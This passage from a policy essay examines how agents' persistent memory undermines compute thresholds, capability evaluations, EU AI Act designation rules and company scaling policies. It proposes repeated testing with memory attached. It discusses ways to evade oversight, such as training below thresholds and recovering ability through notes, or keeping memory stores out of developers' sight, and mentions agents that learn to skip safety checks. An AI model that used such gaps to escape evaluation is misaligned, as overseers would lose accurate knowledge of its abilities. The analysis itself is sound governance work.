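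Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, which is even less than the law counts now. Their reasons are that the observed link between compute and performance comes from pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that measuring again after every small change would be a heavy burden. These reasons apply more strongly to notes, which take less compute and change more often. They would allow for later improvements when setting the threshold, by looking at what finished products can do and perhaps adding a margin of about one order of magnitude.

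Lowering the American threshold tenfold to leave a margin for memory would about double the number of models it covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 and 165 above 10²⁵. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) considers covering too many models acceptable for simple duties such as registration, since the harm is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. It adds that thresholds may be "the only tenable proxy" until governments can evaluate models well. This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold includes too many models, but memory creates the opposite problem, because the threshold may leave out a model that has become dangerous.

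Heim and Koessler expect that to be rare. They argue that improvements after training are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some improvements work better on larger models. The evidence on memory partly supports them. On SkillsBench, the stronger of two models widened its lead when both had skills. But Hippo helped a weak model about as much as a strong one, and GPT-5.4-mini with a borrowed harness beat the larger GPT-5.4 without one. So a smaller model can overtake a larger one when only the smaller one gets help.

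Safety laws, though, are about what a model can do more than how it ranks against other models. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and memory raises a leading model from 80 to 90 and a small one from 50 to 65. The leading model is still far ahead, but the small one is now dangerous too, and a threshold based on models without memory would miss it. Heim and Koessler accept that later improvements can raise a model's absolute ability, so they propose the margin. A margin of ten may be enough for average gains, but it is much less convincing for a single task such as the intrusion-detection one on SkillsBench, which agents never solved without skills and usually solved with them.

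The critics think the link between compute and risk is already too weak. Sara Hooker, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, calls it "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. That paper includes retrieval among the methods that can change a model's risk without more training compute. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to the limited job a threshold has to do. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and may become a worse one, but expect the change to be gradual.

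Pistillo and Villalobos also see a problem with incentives, because a developer can train just below a threshold and recover the lost ability in ways that don't count toward it. Heim and Koessler had listed resistance to this kind of evasion as an advantage of using training compute, since a developer that trains less normally gets a weaker model. Memory weakens that advantage wherever notes are a cheap substitute for training. Davidson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that rules for training would need to be combined with rules for later improvements and for deployment.

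Borrowed skills are the hardest case for the filter, since a small model can follow a procedure it could not have worked out itself. For the related problem of models that learn from an existing model, Pistillo and Villalobos propose multiplying the training compute by up to ten to account for the compute this saves. At the full factor of ten, the count for the start-up in the previous section would rise from 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵, which would put its model above the European threshold.

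The adjustment makes sense for a model that has learned from another through training, because the improvement is in the weights and stays with them. It works badly for a library, because the model would cross the threshold when somebody attached the folder and drop below it when somebody removed it. A folder with one skill for formatting spreadsheets would also get the same factor as a folder with 500 skills for attacking networks.

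A compute threshold therefore works well as a first filter for finding the developers of the most capable models, and memory has done little to change that. But falling below the threshold is only weak evidence that a system is safe.

### When the notes become training data

So far, memory has stayed outside the weights. Several systems from 2026 move it inside, which ought to bring it within the legal definitions.

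*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that collects records of its own attempts and of demonstrations by a stronger model. It then uses those records to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. Afterwards the system tests each skill twice, once using the trained model without the records and once using the original model with them. If the trained model does well enough, the system removes that skill's records from retrieval. Otherwise the agent keeps consulting them.

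On six benchmarks, this agent scored 3.1 to 8.4 points higher than the same 8-billion-parameter model with a memory but frozen weights. The trained model still benefited from the records, losing 2.2 to 5.2 points when Yang and colleagues switched off retrieval.

The training is extremely cheap. In the largest of the reported runs, the system updated the adapter 5,004 times, using four examples of at most 16,384 tokens each time. That is at most 3.3 × 10⁸ tokens, so the compute is no more than about

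6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

The operations in this run now count in principle, but they are far too few to reach a compute threshold. A developer could repeat the run 600,000 times before using 10²⁵ FLOPs. One run uses only 0.05% of the lowest threshold for modified models in the European guidelines, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs.

The inference that produced the records may matter more. Under the European guidelines, computation that generates non-public training data counts. If a developer trained on the experience from the 10,000 tasks in the first example, the 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs used to produce it, over a hundred times the compute of the training run, would probably be added to the total. None of those FLOPs would count if the agent only read its notes. The case is less clear for a developer that trains on the records of a million customers' agents, which use 10²⁶ FLOPs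 in fifty days. That computation probably wouldn't count as generating training data, because the agents were serving customers, but a regulator would need a rule for deciding.

*TIMA* (Sui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the main model frozen and trains a second, 1.5-billion-parameter model beside it. Before each step, the small model turns the recent history into eight vectors, which the harness adds to the main model's input. After the step, the system has no correct answer to train on, so it adjusts the small model so that its vectors make the main model's own reasoning and action more likely, whether or not they succeeded. It skips steps where the main model was very uncertain. These updates during use added about 4.3 points on average over the same system without them.

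Each time the agent works, the weights of a second network change, while the main model's stay fixed. If the law treats the two networks as one model, that model is in training whenever anyone uses it. If it treats them as separate, the agent can keep learning without any change to the model that the threshold covers. The European guidelines exclude auxiliary models such as one that scores answers during training, but this second network takes part in every answer the finished product gives. Its memory is also harder to inspect, because an inspector could find a dangerous procedure in a file of notes but could not read one in eight vectors.

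In another design, the change to the weights doesn't last. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, argue that agents with frozen weights can look up what they have seen but can't learn from it. Their agent writes questions and answers about its work whenever its context window fills up. The system trains an adapter on them, clears the window and continues, but the next episode starts from the original weights. Counting only operations that change the weights would give an odd result here, because the operations behind an adapter that lasts for one episode could count as training, while a folder of notes that an agent uses for a year would add nothing.

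### Context as a temporary change of weights

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the line separates two different things. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that text in the context window has the same effect on a model's output as a certain small change to its weights.

A transformer consists of blocks, each with two main parts. An attention layer gathers information from the context into a vector for the current token, and a feed-forward network then processes that vector, beginning by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the attention layer's output without the context and a_C its output with it. The context changes the result of the multiplication from Wa to Wa_C. Now leave the context out and change the weights instead, by

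ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying the new weights by a gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a_C − a) = Wa_C, which is exactly what the context produced. With single numbers in place of vectors, let W = 3, a = 2 and a_C = 5. The context gives 3 × 5 = 15. The formula gives ΔW = 3 × 3 × 2 / 4 = 4.5, so the new weights also give (3 + 4.5) × 2 = 15.

For real blocks, the change also includes an added vector. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on a simple statistical task, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original result to every position in the text and to later blocks. Innocenti and Achour also tested their version on simple tasks.

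The theorem doesn't show that the model has learned anything worthwhile, because the equivalence holds for any context, including a useless one, and even for a model with random weights. The computer never calculates ΔW, and the stored weights don't change. The formula also contains *a*, which differs from token to token, so in general no single fixed change can replace the context exactly. Dherin and colleagues found a fixed change that approximates the context's effect, but tested it only on a one-layer model.

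It also does not make notes as good as training. A context can produce only the changes that the attention layer's output allows, while training can adjust the weights in other ways. In Continual-ARC, training gave Qwen a clear saving on unseen rules, but notes gave it almost none.

The theorem undermines the idea that an agent with frozen weights must behave like the model its developer originally tested. One token at a time, reading a note can have the same effect as editing the model. The two still differ in law because training leaves a record. A developer can log when a training run took place and how many operations it used, but a change that exists only in the mathematics has no such log.

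An inspector who looked only at the files could also be misled in the other direction. When Yang and colleagues removed 331 of an agent's 600 records from retrieval after training, its score on new questions fell only from 71.1 to 70.9. Deleting the records wouldn't have removed what the adapter had learned from them.

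## Testing an agent with its memory attached

A regulator who can't infer an agent's ability from a compute count can test the agent instead, but the results will go out of date as the agent's memory changes. Before release, testers examine (θ, M_0), the model with an empty memory. A year later, users are running (θ, M_t), the same model with a memory that differs for every customer. The old results still seem to apply because the weights haven't changed.

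An agent's success rate on a particular task can be completely different with and without its memory. A test before release would have found that the GitLab agent never solved four tasks that it solved every time after reading one note.

### A protocol for repeated tests

A regulator could require developers to test the same agent at several points as it gains experience. Researchers have already carried out most of the necessary steps in experiments.

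1. The tester chooses a field where more ability could be dangerous, such as attacks on computer networks, and prepares practice tasks and two sets of test tasks. The "familiar" tests are new tasks in the same setting as the practice. The "new" tests use settings the agent has never met.
2. The agent works through the practice tasks in order, gets feedback and keeps its memory. The tester saves a copy of the memory at fixed points, for example after 100 and 1,000 tasks.
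3. The tester freezes each copy, so that the agent can read it but not add to it, and runs the agent on both sets of tests.
4. The tester runs the reset baseline, the same agent with its memory wiped, on the same tests.
5. The developer reports all the scores, the gain from memory and how fast the gain is growing.
6. The developer repeats the process at intervals after release, with fresh test tasks.

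The practice tasks must give the agent something to learn. Asawa and colleagues accepted a task for their benchmark CL-Bench only if it left room for improvement, had a hidden pattern that ran through all its problems, and gave feedback from which an agent could discover the pattern. They argue that stringing together questions from existing benchmarks doesn't work, because a capable model can answer unrelated questions without learning anything from them.

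One practice run also isn't enough to measure how well an agent learns. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times, varying the order of the problems, and found that agents often held on to early false beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. An agent that starts with an unlucky guess could therefore look much less able to learn in a single run than it is.

The tester should also run step 2 twice, once with the product as shipped and once with the best memory design an expert can devise. In the grid-puzzle experiment, expert guidance raised GLM's saving on familiar rules from 0.12 to 0.74. The lower figure is closer to what a casual user would get, and the higher one is closer to what a determined attacker could get.

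### Reading the slope

Because learning tends to slow down, it makes sense to measure growth per tenfold increase in experience. If p(t) is the score after t practice tasks,

slope = [p(t₂) − p(t₁)] / [log₁₀ t₂ − log₁₀ t₁].

Suppose the tests give these results:

| Practice tasks completed | Familiar tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reset baseline) | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 46% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 42% |

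For each tenfold increase in tasks, the agent's score rises 9 points on familiar tests and 1 point on new ones. If the regulator considers 60% on the familiar tests dangerous, the agent is 5 points below that level. At 9 points per tenfold increase, it would reach 60% after 10^(3 + 5/9), or about 3,600, tasks. The next test should therefore take place before any agent in use has done that many.

The forecast assumes that the trend continues. On ByteDance Seed's learning curves, performance rises slowly at first and then faster, so a forecast based on the early slope can be too low. It can also be too high, as with Hippo's two rivals, which got worse as their notes accumulated.

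Chance is a bigger problem. For scores near 50%, the difference between two scores has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / n),

where n is the number of independent attempts behind each score. With 200 attempts the margin is 10 points, so a slope of 9 could easily be zero. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 2,100 attempts. Comparing the agent with itself on the same tasks lowers these numbers somewhat, but a regulator who asks for a slope has to ask for large tests too.

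The scores matter as much as the gain from memory. An agent that scores 95% with an empty memory can gain at most 5 percentage points, and it is already above the score considered dangerous. A test that every recent model does well on is too easy to measure what memory adds.

### What the European Code of Practice requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the nearest thing to an official rule on repeated testing. It describes how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act, though providers may also show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission can enforce the duties by, for example, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

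The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models, not whole AI systems, but it asks providers to consider the software around the model as far as they can foresee it. It also treats "versions with access to different tools" as versions of the same model, so a model with a memory tool is arguably one of the versions a provider has to assess. The chapter lists the capability "to adaptively learn new tasks" as a possible source of systemic risk.

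Its rules on elicitation require testers to use state-of-the-art methods, such as adapting the harness and tools. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and test it in the way the provider expects customers to use it. For a product with a memory feature, that means testing with the feature switched on.

The elicitation rules don't specify whether the memory should contain anything. An agent with an empty folder has the same tool as a customer's agent but none of its experience. The requirement to match what misusers could do is the better reason to test with a full folder, since someone planning an attack can collect notes and skills beforehand.

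The Code provides for further testing after release in several ways:

- Providers run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. The examples include elapsed time, training compute, inference compute and changes in the tools a model can use. A provider could add the number of tasks an agent has completed.
- A provider must update its risk report if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example is a material change in capability through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Another is a material change in how people use the model.
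- For its most capable models, a provider must send the European Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

An update to the report requires a full risk assessment, although the provider can reuse the parts that still apply.

Launching a memory feature could easily meet the second condition. If a provider deliberately changes a model and the change requires an update, the provider has to finish the assessment before releasing the change. But if a customer's folder grows for a year, the provider has to act only within a reasonable time after it becomes aware of a problem, and it may never see the folder. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's full process as one for major deployment decisions, such as a new release or a significant update, and no one makes such a decision when an agent saves another note.

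The six-month rule would catch gradual growth, but it has an exception for models whose capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report. A provider that looks only at the weights might conclude that nothing has changed and skip further testing. But it can't know this without testing an agent that has been in use, so the exception is safe only if the provider runs that test first.

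### More attempts or more experience

In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compares the testing reports of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the Code's elicitation rules. The practices recorded in the paper include flexible token limits in tests of cyberattack skills, and "pass@5" results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under pass@5, a task counts as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

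Extra attempts can partly substitute for memory, as they did in Hippo's tests. If an agent's attempts are independent and each has a 20% chance of success, the agent has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

The substitution fails when the agent has no chance of succeeding without memory. The GitLab agent's eight failures would have given it a pass@8 of zero on each of the four tasks, and further attempts would not have helped if the misleading link stopped it every time. Tests of dangerous abilities contain many tasks on which a model scores zero, and a single good note could change those results most.

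### How Anthropic's rules changed

Companies also set rules for themselves. Such frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), once contained an explicit rule for improvements that don't come from training compute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to run a comprehensive assessment whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The rule covered existing models as well as new ones, and Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

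Effective compute combines the number of training operations with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold rise means a model performs on relevant tasks as if its developer had used four times the training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, a fourfold rise adds 5 × log₁₀ 4 ≈ 3 points. At that rate, the 8-point gain from memory in the previous section's example is equivalent to about a fortyfold rise, ten times the fourfold trigger.

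However, Anthropic defined effective compute for pretrained models and put improvements to prompts and harnesses under the six-month condition. It used calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for what those improvements add. For memory, a calendar has the advantage that tests happen on schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed that the agent has improved.

The interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) writes in its history of the policy that it finished one round of tests three days late and moved to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. It also admits that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. Practice runs with memory would take longer to prepare, so testing every three months could miss most of what memory can do.

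Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, has no trigger based on effective compute. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must include capability test results, but the policy doesn't expressly require new tests for every report.

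Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. An older model whose customers have built up good notes wouldn't meet that condition and would wait for the next report. The rule for internal models is broader. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. That could apply to a research agent whose notes have made it more capable, provided that Anthropic checks for this.

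The current policy requires Anthropic to explain its reasoning about risk more fully than before, and the reports may appear more often than the old tests did. But the 2025 version made clear when a better harness would lead to a new test, and the current version mostly leaves that to the company's judgement.

### What system cards compare

A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Two recent cards from Anthropic assess risk largely by comparing the new model with another of the company's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, and concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model isn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already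 judged to pose very low alignment risk.

The Code of Practice lets a provider do less testing if a model scores no higher on light benchmarks than one the provider has already found acceptable and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi found Anthropic's reasoning fair but disliked that the company used a stronger model as a reason to skip much of the manual testing. He also worries that many of the tests are so easy for current models that they reveal little.

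Comparing two models that use memory is sound only if their memories are similar. In the database tests described earlier, Opus 5 scored 0.564 without memory and Opus 5.5 scored 0.655. With a folder of notes as its memory, Opus 5 scored about 0.82. A developer that approved Opus 5.5 based on its score of 0.655, and then approved Opus 5 because it was the weaker model, would have missed that Opus 5 scored well above 0.655 with its notes. Database questions aren't dangerous, but the same mistake is possible with any test.

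To judge what a card's results imply about an agent in long use, a reader needs to know whether the tested agent had persistent memory, what was in it at the start, and whether notes from one task were available on the next. Listing a memory tool isn't enough, because the harness may wipe the memory folder after each task.

The details matter most in cybersecurity. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. One of the card's tests is named after version 147 of the Firefox web browser. An agent that had worked on Firefox's code for months might have notes on how the parts of the code fit together and where earlier faults were. The protocol could measure the value of those notes by using new faults in Firefox as the familiar tasks and faults in other programs as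 the new tasks.

### The number of possible memories

One objection to the protocol is that nobody can test every memory an agent might have. The agent could read any text, and it writes different notes if it does the practice tasks in a different order.

A tester can reduce the problem by looking for the worst realistic case. The tester fills the memory with the best available published procedures, expert instructions, and skills written by a stronger model, rather than waiting for the agent to learn. In the earlier notation, this is a search for the item c that makes success most likely. If the agent still fails with expert instructions in its memory, its own notes are less likely to help it succeed. The test can't rule out a better note that the tester didn't find.

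A seeded memory can also be unrealistically good. If a note contains the full solution, the test measures only whether the model can copy it. The tester therefore has to decide who the likely attacker is and include only what that person could find or write. The Code's requirement to match the abilities of relevant misusers supports this limit.

Safety training can hide the result, since a model that refuses a request neither completes the task nor writes a useful note about it. The Code avoids this problem by giving testing teams access to versions with the fewest safeguards. But a successful worst-case library would be dangerous, because anyone who stole it could attach it to another model, so the laboratory would have to protect it about as carefully as the weights.

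Seeded memories and practice runs complement each other. A seeded memory takes days to prepare and covers deliberate misuse. A practice run is slower, but it can uncover methods the experts didn't think of.

Memory can also preserve bad habits, as when an agent learned from a lucky success to give up halfway through a search. Ability tests miss habits that don't lower the score, such as skipping a safety check, so testers also have to read the agent's notes and watch how it works.

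### Time and money

A large developer can afford this testing. In Hippo's tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, a task cost about two dollars. Five practice runs of 1,000 tasks each make 5,000 tasks. Testing at baseline and at two later points, with 2,100 attempts on each of the two test sets each time, adds 12,600. The total of 17,600 tasks would cost about $35,000, while a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million. ACE, the most expensive system in CL-Bench, cost $62.80 per full run. Tasks that take many hours or need an expert to grade them would cost far more, and the expense would strain a small company's budget sooner.

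Time for practice is harder to provide. A tester can run thousands of test attempts at once, but the agent has to do the practice tasks one after another, since each starts from the notes left by the last. At 20 minutes per task, 1,000 tasks take 14 days nonstop, and 10,000 take 139 days. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, including the time to design them and analyse the results. Even if practice took up all four weeks, the agent could complete only about 2,000 tasks.

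Deployed agents don't always have this limit. A thousand agents that write to one shared store could finish 10,000 tasks in under three and a half hours. If a product works that way, the tester also has to run many agents on a shared store, or the test agents' practice will fall behind ordinary use almost immediately.

A developer can leave a safety margin for the experience that a test can't reach. The Code requires this margin, which should account for, among other things, under-elicitation and capability improvements after the assessment. In the example above, an agent likely to gain ten times as much experience before the next test could gain 9 points. Adding 3 points for error gives a margin of 12, so with a danger line of 60%, the agent should score no more than 48% when tested. It already exceeds that limit after 1,000 tasks, when it scores 55%.

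The Code gives no number for the margin, and experience suggests a precise one is hard to justify. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support confident predictions of that kind. A slope measured in practice runs would provide some evidence for a margin, though a developer would still have to guess how quickly its customers' agents gain experience.

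### Stores the developer can't see

The most difficult objection is that the developer may have no access to M_t. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a client-side design, in which the model requests a change to a file and the customer's software carries it out. The customer decides where to keep the files and can encrypt them.

Anthropic's servers still process any note that the agent reads, because the text has to enter the context window. But the tool is eligible for zero data retention, which means Anthropic stores none of the data after returning the response. Under that arrangement, Anthropic could at most check notes as they pass through. It would never see a file that the agent didn't open, and it would have no record of how the folder had grown. If a customer runs an open-weight model on their own machines, nothing passes through the developer's servers.

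Hosted memory is easier to examine. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores that customers create through the company's service. Every change produces a permanent version, and customers can restore the memory to an earlier state. With a customer's permission, a tester could use those versions as the frozen copies in step 3 and measure a real agent's slope without waiting for it to learn again.

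For private stores, the customer could run the tests instead. The developer would supply a test agent, and the customer would attach a read-only copy of the store and send back only the scores. This would keep the notes private, but the customer would see the test tasks, so each round would need new ones.

A regulator could ask for such tests on a sample of agents in use, but finding rare problems takes a large sample. If one memory store in a thousand gives an agent a dangerous ability, a random sample of 300 stores has only a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26% chance of including one. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 stores. A much smaller sample is enough to estimate how fast typical agents improve, which a developer needs to know to set its margin.

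The sample also has to be random, and it probably won't be if customers can decline. Companies with trade secrets in their notes have good reason to refuse, and anyone preparing an attack has even more reason to. Sampling therefore mainly checks ordinary use, and developers would still need seeded memories to estimate what a hostile customer could do.

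## Other signals regulators could use

Testing an agent with its memory attached takes weeks, and a regulator can't order such tests for every agent on the market. It needs quicker ways to decide which agents to test first. Training compute is one signal it could use, but it stays the same when an agent's memory grows. Several alternatives already exist in law or in detailed proposals. The usefulness of each depends on what it measures, who holds the data, whether it changes when memory makes an agent more capable, and how it can mislead a regulator or let a company avoid scrutiny.

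### The European criteria for designating a model

The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The list in Prighter's *Annex XIII* starts with the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output, none of which change when a model saves a note to memory.

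Point (e) is more relevant to memory. It covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks", its autonomy and "the tools it has access to", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Those tools include memory tools, and an agent that masters a new job by keeping notes has learned a new task. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's information site, autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model that underlies agents.

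However, the wording describes how well a model can learn, not what an agent has already learned and saved in its folder. Two agents running on the same model, one with an empty folder and the other with 500 tested skills, would get the same result under point (e) unless the Commission decides to evaluate the model with the skills attached. Point (e) could justify action against a model that learns unusually well before anyone has built a large store for it, but it won't register the store's later growth.

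A designation also applies to the model, so the duties fall on the model's provider. If another company built the skill library, it would have none of those duties, and every other user of the same weights would be using a designated model.

According to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also amend the criteria in Annex XIII, so it could add persistent memory to them without a new act of Parliament. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, which makes it hard for a company to escape by staying just under a single threshold but also means that nothing happens automatically.

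Much of the evidence would have to come from the provider's own tests. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if dangerous properties bring a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to investigate them. A provider could avoid having to report what its model can do with a full memory by never testing it that way.

### Counting users

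Annex XIII also includes the number of users. Under point (f), the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Point (g) adds the number of registered end-users.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to count a model's users. Each company that hosts a model would report how many people sent it more than N requests in a period such as a month, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model. Only people who interact with the model directly would count, so someone who only read an article it wrote would not.

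The hosting companies mostly have these figures already. Outsiders can't reconstruct them from downloads or news coverage, and surveys don't work well because people often don't know which model they are using. Users are harder to count when they reach a model through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests to it. A company that builds an app this way appears as one user even if a million people use the app. Röttger and colleagues propose that the app's operator report too, and they accept some double counting.

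Memory affects the number of users only indirectly, if better agents attract more customers, and a price cut could have the same effect. Counting users also treats a person with a thousand agents the same as a person with one, which is a serious weakness if the thousand agents learn from each other.

Röttger and colleagues worry mainly about biased models gradually influencing millions of people, and they don't think wide use alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. The number of users is best treated as a measure of how far a bad procedure stored in memory could spread, not of what an agent can do.

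### Systems that continue to learn after sale

The AI Act regulates some AI systems by their purpose, whichever model they run on. Systems for recruitment, education, law enforcement and several other listed uses are "high-risk". Before selling such a system, a provider must do a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

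CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre on regulation, explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them.

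Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that follows its own notes well. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, argue that facts a chatbot remembers about its user change the model's input but not the model. They accept, however, that remembering might count as adapting the AI *system*. Since the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems, they may be the part of the Act where a growing memory matters most directly.

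Suppose a recruitment agent saves a note that applicants from one university usually get the job. It reads that note in later sessions and starts ranking those applicants higher. Nobody has changed the weights, but the agent now treats groups of people differently, which could affect its compliance with the Act. If the provider's assessment allowed the agent to save only facts about job requirements, the note would fall outside those limits.

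These rules have three large gaps. The rules don't apply yet, since the deadline for the listed uses is now 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, which contains the delay, became applicable on 27 July 2026.

General-purpose assistants usually fall outside the high-risk rules. CERRE points out that they have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved starting point to compare later versions with. If a company turns an assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company's position is less clear if its staff only ask the assistant to summarise applications.

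Providers can also choose how broadly to write the first assessment. If a provider declares that "the agent may learn better ways of doing its job", almost any later change counts as foreseen, so the declaration limits almost nothing. Assessors would have to reject declarations that vague.

### Declaring changes in advance

Medical regulators have more experience with this problem, because software that reads scans can improve as it processes more patients' data. In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

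A similar plan for an agent could list the kinds of entries it may save, who may share them, and how far its abilities may grow before the company has to file a report. A support agent might be allowed to save facts about customers' software freely, but new programs only after a test. The company might have to report if the agent's score on network-attack tasks rose five points above its score with an empty memory.

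Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers can currently limit in advance how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. The effect depends on data that nobody has seen yet. Future notes are just as unpredictable, but a company can freeze the folder of notes, test the agent with it and restore an older copy if the result is too high. A plan can therefore limit the tested result without predicting it. However, the agent learns more slowly because it can't use new notes until they pass the test.

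The company also needs a rule for how much change is worth reporting. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring a model's ability in several broad areas before and after a modification and adding up the differences:

d = Σ_i |C_after,i − C_before,i|

Here C_i is the score in area i. The measure was designed for modified models, but a regulator could use it to compare an agent with and without its notes. Suppose an agent scores 50, 60, 40 and 70 in four areas with an empty memory, and 51, 60, 54 and 71 with a full one. The total change is 16. A retrained model that gained five points in every area would have a total change of 20. If the reporting limit were 18, the retrained model would have to be reported, but the agent would not, despite its 14-point jump in one area.

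Memory tends to produce this second pattern, with large gains on particular tasks. A limit on the largest single difference would therefore suit it better than the sum, which Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer for general-purpose models. They also describe a finer measure that compares the two versions' answers question by question and corrects for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

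If two versions agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 60% by chance, their similarity is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. This measure can detect a narrow change if the test includes questions the change affects, but it doesn't show whether the answers got better.

Whichever measure a regulator chooses, the company should compare each version with the one first approved. An agent that gains four points every quarter never exceeds a five-point limit between consecutive quarterly reports, yet it gains 16 points in a year.

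A plan for one system can still omit its effects on others. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its alarms on the ward. If the first program's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, the alarms may become less reliable, although nobody has changed the second program. Agents that read one another's notes depend on each other in the same way.

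### Monitoring how people use a model

A regulator could also look for signs of memory in the records that AI services already keep. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing models while they run: six for monitoring, seven for verifying records and seven for enforcing rules. He rates fifteen as having commercial technology in production at one or more of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which means only that the technology exists. Ansari assigned the ratings himself, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five.

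He then judged each mechanism against adversaries with low, medium or high resources in four roles, including the user of a model and the company that deploys it. He found thirteen of the twenty adequate against a user with few resources. He found nine adequate against a deploying company with few resources, two against one with medium resources, and none against a state-level deployer. A state can run the model on its own computers, where a commercial provider's meters and filters don't operate.

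A handful of the mechanisms bear on memory.

- **Retrieval logs** record which documents the software retrieved, what text it passed to the model, and which sources the model cited. They come closest to showing memory at work, because they can reveal that one entry influences thousands of tasks. But nothing in current logs would expose tampering, and the model writes the citations itself.
- **Token counts** separate the tokens a model reads, writes, uses for reasoning and reuses from a cache. A high cache count may look like memory, but OpenAI's standard cache lasts an hour at most. Good notes can make an agent read less, so its token count may fall as it becomes more capable.
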